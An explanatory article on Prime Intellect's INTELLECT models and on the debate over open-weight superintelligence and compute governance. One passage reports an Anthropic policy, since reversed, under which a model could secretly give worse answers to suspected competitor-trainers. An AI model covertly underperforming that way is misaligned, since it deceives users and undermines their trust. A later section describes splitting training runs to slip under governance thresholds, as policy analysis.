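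Training was also unstable. GRPO multiplies each token's effect on the weights by a ratio, *r*, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the training step. With the settings used here, it caps *r* at 1.2 for tokens in good attempts but has no upper limit for those in bad ones. If a bad attempt has a relative score of −1 and one of its tokens has become 100 times more likely, that token counts as −100, enough to distort the whole update. The engineers capped *r* at 4 for bad attempts, which reduces the effect to −4.

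This helped, but larger models still became unstable over time. In all the preparatory runs, the model collapsed soon after its choice of tokens started to become more random. Limiting the size of each update only postponed the collapse. QwQ-32B was less stable than a similar model from DeepSeek, and the engineers suspect this was because it had already gone through reinforcement learning. If they are right, this is a problem for Weisser, who told TBPN Digest that the aim was to improve open models week after week.

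The engineers also wanted users to choose how long the model thinks. They put a target length in each prompt and subtracted 0.0003 points for every token the answer was over or under it, so an answer 1,000 tokens too long lost 0.3 points. Smaller models learned to meet their targets quickly, but INTELLECT-2 did not learn to do so before training ended. Length control could also have made weaker machines more useful, since Prime Intellect had planned to give them the problems with short target lengths.

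### The datasets and the Environments Hub

Prime Intellect also pooled machines to produce training data, which requires even less coordination because the model's weights stay the same. SYNTHETIC-1, from February 2025, contains two million worked solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its programming problems became part of INTELLECT-2's 285,000 training tasks. SYNTHETIC-2 followed in July with four million solutions, and the engineers took many of INTELLECT-3's programming tasks from it.

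Prime Intellect tested a two-stage training approach on INTELLECT-MATH, a small math model from early 2025. The company first trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions, then used reinforcement learning. It later used the same approach for INTELLECT-3.

The Environments Hub, which opened in August 2025, collects environments for reinforcement learning. Each environment is a software package containing tasks, any tools the model may use, and a program that scores the results. Developers can publish environments there, and others can use them without changing their training software. The hub had more than 500 by the time INTELLECT-3 came out. They ranged from theorem proving to tax work, and INTELLECT-3 used only a small fraction of them. Outsiders could now contribute by writing tasks, which requires expertise but no expensive hardware.

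### INTELLECT-3

INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Prime Intellect's engineers started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They first trained it to imitate about 217 billion tokens of existing answers and reasoning, much of it written by DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning on math, programming, science, logic, web research and software engineering.

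Prime Intellect did all of this in one cluster, according to the technical report. Both stages together took two months on 512 H200 GPUs in 64 servers. The servers shared storage and were connected at 400 gigabits per second by InfiniBand, a type of network built for data centers. This was nearly 700 times the average speed at which INTELLECT-2's contributors had received the model's weights. During reinforcement learning, 16 servers updated the model and 44 produced rollouts.

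In October 2025, Weisser told WIRED about training on hardware in different locations. That describes INTELLECT-2 but not INTELLECT-3, which was probably already training in its cluster at the time. He may have been referring to what the software could do, since PRIME-RL can still use rollouts from several clusters. Contributors' machines had also helped produce some of the data, but the INTELLECT-3 run itself is not evidence for decentralized training.

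The main technical advance was a better way to handle long answers. INTELLECT-3's rollouts could be up to 65,536 tokens long, and waiting for the slowest would have left many GPUs idle. Instead, the software started a new group of rollouts as soon as another finished, and it switched to newer weights in the middle of an answer. One rollout could come from several versions of the model, but the software discarded any that involved more than eight. A training step took 25 minutes, and would have taken more than twice as long without these mid-answer updates.

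| Test (% correct) | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 71.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 84.6 |

The fairest comparison is with GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai made from the same pretrained model. INTELLECT-3 beat it on every test, by as much as 8 points, so a small company did better than the model's original developer at this stage of training. It's unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitating DeepSeek-R1, although scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning stopped. DeepSeek v3.2, which is about six times as large, beat INTELLECT-3 on everything in the table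 except math.

Prime Intellect did not publish a cost. Two months on 512 GPUs comes to about 750,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1.1 million at the $1.49 an hour the company's market charged for an H200 in early 2025. This estimate leaves out salaries and the much larger expense of pretraining, which Z.ai paid for. In an interview about the release, which TBPN Digest summarized in December 2025, Weisser said a company could train a model in its own specialty for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

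### No successor so far

In November 2025, Prime Intellect said it was still training INTELLECT-3 and expected to release an improved version. As of 5 June 2026, its blog listed no improved version, new INTELLECT model or new decentralized run, and there has been no sign of one since. Other companies, such as Covenant AI and Pluralis, carried out the large decentralized runs of 2026.

Prime Intellect has instead supported other developers' models. Weisser said in December 2025 that it had helped another company release a small pretrained model and that 2,000 H100s were being prepared for a much larger one. The company was probably Arcee AI, although TBPN Digest has "RCI". In June 2026 Prime Intellect joined a coalition developing Nvidia's open Nemotron models. For the rewrite of Prime Agent that autumn, Thomas and colleagues ran the AI agents on GLM-5.3, a newer model from the same family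 as INTELLECT-3's base model.

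## Weisser's case for many open superintelligences, and the objections to it

Weisser believes that the greatest danger from advanced AI is that a few governments and companies will control it, and that the world would be safer with many open systems. Some AI safety researchers share the first belief. The second is harder to defend, because nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous and because defenses may not keep up with attacks. Weisser's claim that decentralized training makes compute governance pointless goes beyond the evidence.

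### From superintelligence to open models

Weisser set out the argument in early 2025 on Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. It starts with a forecast that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will probably arrive within a decade. He expected fast progress in software and math, and slower progress in biology because it is harder to simulate. He also expected reliability to hold AI back, since a self-driving car that works 95% of the time is useless. The forecast for software has held up well. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that by August 2026 Anthropic produced 80% of its code with its own coding tool.

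Weisser described the biggest risk as "full centralization of superintelligence by a few nation states and big tech giants", which would leave most people with no say. This could happen even if a superintelligence did exactly what its owners wanted, because it would make them more powerful.

People with different views of AI share this worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning that AI could escape human control, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best AIs, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether or not it goes rogue.

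Weisser's answer is to give everyone a superintelligence. He said ordinary people could not defend themselves against such a system unless they had one too. Labenz described the result as a balance of power in which everyone's AI keeps everyone else's in check, so no single actor can dominate or make a mistake that ruins the rest.

For this to work, people need both the models and the means to improve them. On a panel recorded in AI Engineer's *Local Models* (2026), Weisser said that Prime Intellect had wanted from the beginning to open up "the full stack to train the models". In The Index's podcast episode *Building & Training Open AI Intelligence* (2025), he presented superintelligence as a public good that everyone should own.

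### Would many systems keep one another in check?

Labenz liked this vision but struggled to picture a stable version of it. A balance of power restrains actors who fear retaliation, so it would do little to stop a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Nielsen also warns that superintelligence will make dangerous technologies easier to create, and this problem gets worse as more people have access. If power itself is the danger, giving it to everyone is risky, as is leaving it to a few companies.

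Open weights also wouldn't make people equally powerful. Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running advanced models at scale takes specialized chips that most people can't afford. A company running a million copies of a model would still have a huge advantage over a town running one. Weisser's plan for shared ownership might have narrowed this gap, but Prime Intellect seems to have dropped the plan.

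Competition between many AI systems could also weaken people's influence. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) summarized a research paper on this, *Gradual Disempowerment*, in his newsletter *Import AI 398*. He explained that companies and governments that rely on AI instead of human workers have less reason to listen to people, even if the AI is safe. Kryś and colleagues cite the same paper as a reason to spread access to AI widely. But a thousand companies with open models would have as much reason to replace their workers as five companies with closed ones. Weisser expects most people to live as financially independent people do now, working on whatever they find meaningful. They would need an income from somewhere, which is why ownership matters so much to his argument.

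### Can openness make models safer?

Weisser told Labenz that the world would be much safer if all frontier models were open. Outsiders could then look for ways around a model's safeguards and fix the weaknesses they found, as programmers do with the open software behind the internet and blockchains. He said he would not want to trust a black box with health care or children's education.

Labenz replied that an open model is still largely a black box. Researchers can read a program's code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Having the weights helps researchers study what happens inside a model, and Labenz wanted the big labs to give safety researchers more access. But researchers are not close to being able to show that a model won't do something harmful.

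At the 2026 panel, Lucas Atkins, chief technology officer of Arcee AI, made a stronger argument for open models, based on reliability. Users who run an open model themselves know exactly which model they are running and can keep it as long as they like. Atkins said that when Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable model, many businesses turned to Chinese open models because nobody could take those away.

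The same permanence makes mistakes impossible to undo. Labenz's example was R1, from January 2025, with which DeepSeek showed that further training could make existing midsize open models much better at reasoning, probably far better than those models' developers had expected. If a similar discovery made a released model dangerous, nobody could recall the copies. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies that Prime Intellect signed, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

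Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who founded Creative Commons, spent years campaigning for open software but does not extend that support to powerful AI. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free," Lessig said in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He rejected the comparison with open software, noting that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear bombs. The comparison also fails because most users of open software want its flaws fixed, but someone who plans to misuse a model will keep the unfixed version.

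Lessig thought the models of the time posed little risk and said open models might be the only way for poorer countries to get AI. He wanted better protections first, such as chips that can shut off a dangerous model and safeguards that users can't remove. Weisser also favors some caution. When Labenz asked him about AI scientists, he said developers should build them in small steps, with testing, before making them available to everyone.

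Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes a position between the two. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he objects to a few companies deciding who may do research at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which its model could secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competitors. Konwinski wants a publicly and privately funded "research commons" that would give independent scientists large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. This would let many more people check for dangers without giving the weights to everyone. He does not explain who would decide which of the commons' models to release, the question on which Weisser and Lessig disagree.

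### Misuse, defense and METAGENE-1

Weisser argues that nearly everyone will use advanced AI responsibly, as they do cars and the internet, so governments should concentrate on the few who don't. He also favors Vitalik Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration (d/acc), or speeding up technologies that protect people. But even if misuse is rare, one person with a powerful enough tool could do enormous harm, so the argument depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

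His best example of a defensive technology is METAGENE-1, a model for spotting pandemics early. Researchers from the University of Southern California, Prime Intellect and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which monitors sewage for new diseases, built the model (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025, *METAGENE-1*). Hagemann is a co-author of the paper, but Weisser is not.

The observatory and its partners collected sewage from American cities, mainly in California and Missouri, over six months. They sequenced the genetic material in it, which came from tens of thousands of species, and got 1.5 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, in fragments mostly 100 to 300 letters long. About 55% of the fragments matched bacteria, 2% matched viruses and 41% matched nothing known. The model, which has 7 billion parameters, learned to predict what comes next in each fragment. If it predicts a new fragment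 badly, that fragment is unlike ordinary sewage and may be worth investigating.

In one test, the model had to tell fragments of human viruses from other fragments. It scored 93.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 87.9 for the best of the other models. But Liu and colleagues had chosen the virus fragments by matching them to known genomes, so the test doesn't show that the model would recognize a new virus. In another test, the model's prediction error averaged 1.2 for sequences from sewage and more than 5 for human DNA, mouse DNA and random sequences, which made the sewage easy to tell from the rest. Finding a few fragments of a new virus among millions of ordinary ones would be much harder.

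Labenz admired the project because the model seemed so hard to misuse. It can process at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 2,300 base pairs, while a coronavirus genome has about 30,000. Liu and colleagues write more cautiously that this limit makes the model less useful for designing genetic sequences.

METAGENE-1 shows that a small project can produce a useful defensive tool. Weisser seems to have put the computing cost at $20,000 to $30,000, which is plausible for a model of this size. The developers used 32 GPUs in one cluster, so it is not an example of decentralized training. But the model is safe to release because it does so little. A general AI scientist that could help design vaccines could probably also help design pathogens. Liu and colleagues, including Hagemann, warn that larger models of the same kind could be dangerous and call for "rigorous safety assessments" before anyone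 decides to release them, which is a more cautious policy than making all frontier models open.

Early detection is also only the first step in a defense. Weisser said a new pandemic would not be a problem once the world had early warning, vaccines and other protections, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute vaccines. The prospects are better in cybersecurity, where defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, as the signatories of the Microsoft letter argue. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and defenses have time to develop. Weisser wants open models to be at the frontier, which would remove that extra time.

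### Estimates of doom and rules for closed models

Many people in AI give a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Weisser considers the concept harmful. He said people often copy a number from someone else and can't explain it, then use it to justify drastic policies. He said some even call for a world government, which he considers a bigger risk than the scenarios it is meant to prevent.

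Labenz's own answer is anywhere from 5% to 95%. He agreed that exact figures aren't very useful, but said the wide range reflected real uncertainty and that the possibility of losing control still deserved attention. Weisser also made judgments about probability, though without numbers. He told Labenz that in the near future the probabilities were "stacked in favor of good outcomes" and that AI's benefits far outweighed its risks. These judgments need as much support as anyone else's.

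Weisser argued that closed models should face stricter rules than open ones because outsiders can't examine them. He wanted companies to let independent experts look inside their models instead of only sending them questions. This is a good argument for inspecting closed models, but it doesn't show that open models need less regulation overall. A company can monitor how people use a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, while developers of an open model have to find any serious danger before they release it.

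### The European and Californian laws

Weisser told Labenz that the EU AI Act would go down in history as one of the worst ideas for Europe, that it had achieved nothing, and that AI in Europe was now "dead". Both founders had left Europe, and he said its approach to regulation was part of the reason.

It was too early to tell what the law had achieved, because its rules for developers of general-purpose models only took effect in August 2025. Europe still has AI companies, including France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs, which both signed the July 2026 letter. The law's strictest requirements for general-purpose models, which include safety evaluations, apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. INTELLECT-1 was trained with less than a hundredth of that. The law may still have discouraged small companies, as Weisser claimed, but he offered no figures.

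He also criticized SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Weisser said even its supporters thought the rules should have been national. Labenz had opposed one draft because it gave too much power to a small appointed board, but he thought the final version was reasonable. As he understood it, the bill would mainly have required developers to publish a safety plan and accept some scrutiny. California passed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025.

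More broadly, Weisser objected that responsible developers obey regulations while others ignore them or move. He pointed to Bitcoin miners, many of whom went to the United States after China banned mining, and to the growth of data centers in Malaysia and Singapore. He also said that some major funders of AI policy work regretted their donations, but he didn't name any.

### Does decentralized training defeat compute governance?

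Compute governance depends on large AI data centers being few and easy to find. Weisser told Labenz that if decentralized training worked, compute governance made "0 sense", "especially how it's done right now". He said Clark had urged policymakers to reconsider.

Clark's own claim was milder. After the release of INTELLECT-1, he wrote in *Import AI* (2024) that distributed training would make many things in AI policy "harder to do". A government can fairly easily track cloud customers with 5,000 GPUs, but not everyone who has 100. He later imagined models training "below the waterline" of government monitoring. When INTELLECT-2 began, he wrote in *Import AI 409* (2025) that groups of organizations might pool their computers and become a new kind of AI developer, provided their models were good enough to be worth money. He also thought computing power still mattered a great deal.

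Kryś and colleagues, who study compute governance, warn that developers could split a training run among several cloud companies so that no part reaches a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split their deposits. If a network had no central operator, there might be nobody a government could order to shut it down. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if decentralized methods keep improving.

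These researchers want to change the rules rather than abandon them. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that a well-funded developer could get around rules that rely only on detecting large clusters. He recommends also tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. The largest data centers would remain easy to find because of their size and electricity use.

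Kryś and colleagues add that export controls on chips still matter, because low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The biggest companies benefit from the same methods, and Google DeepMind (2026) has since presented a new version of DiLoCo for training across data centers around the world.

Decentralized training poses little challenge to existing thresholds for now. The largest pooled run so far used about a twentieth of the computing that triggers the EU's strictest rules, and Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning runs relied on central servers that a government could have shut down. Clark's "harder" is therefore more accurate than Weisser's "0 sense", though this could change if pooled runs become much larger.

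### DeepSeek and the gap between open and closed models

Weisser's argument also requires open models to be nearly as good as closed ones, since a much weaker system could not keep a stronger one in check. In early 2025 many people thought R1 had closed the gap. The scores Clark reported put it almost level with OpenAI's o1, at 79.8% to 79.2% on a math competition and 65.9% to 67.2% in programming. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, and Clark thought the reaction to R1 was "a bit overhyped".

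The gap looked small again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The commentator Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that it showed open models could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones, though this was his judgment, not a measurement.

If Willison is right, open models have come close to the frontier, as Weisser hoped. But companies trained the leading ones on their own large clusters, rather than on computers pooled by many people, and chose to give them away. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralized training would matter more if companies stopped releasing their models, which they could do. At the 2026 panel, Weisser said Nvidia's Nemotron and Arcee's Trinity might be the two best open models from outside China, though he added that someone should check.

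China's lead in open models soon became a political issue in the United States. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes how, on 24 July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed a possible ban and shared the open-weights letter. Prime Intellect was on the list of signatories by August. The list includes only organizations, but Weisser personally signed The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models.

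The letter makes several of Weisser's arguments, including that relying on a few closed models is dangerous. However, its signatories include Google, Meta and OpenAI, large companies whose power he wants to limit, and it says nothing about shared ownership. It also defends distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Prime Intellect has a stake in this, since INTELLECT-3 and the chat version of INTELLECT-1 both learned from other companies' open models.

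Anthropic didn't sign. According to Willison, it responded three days later that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation".
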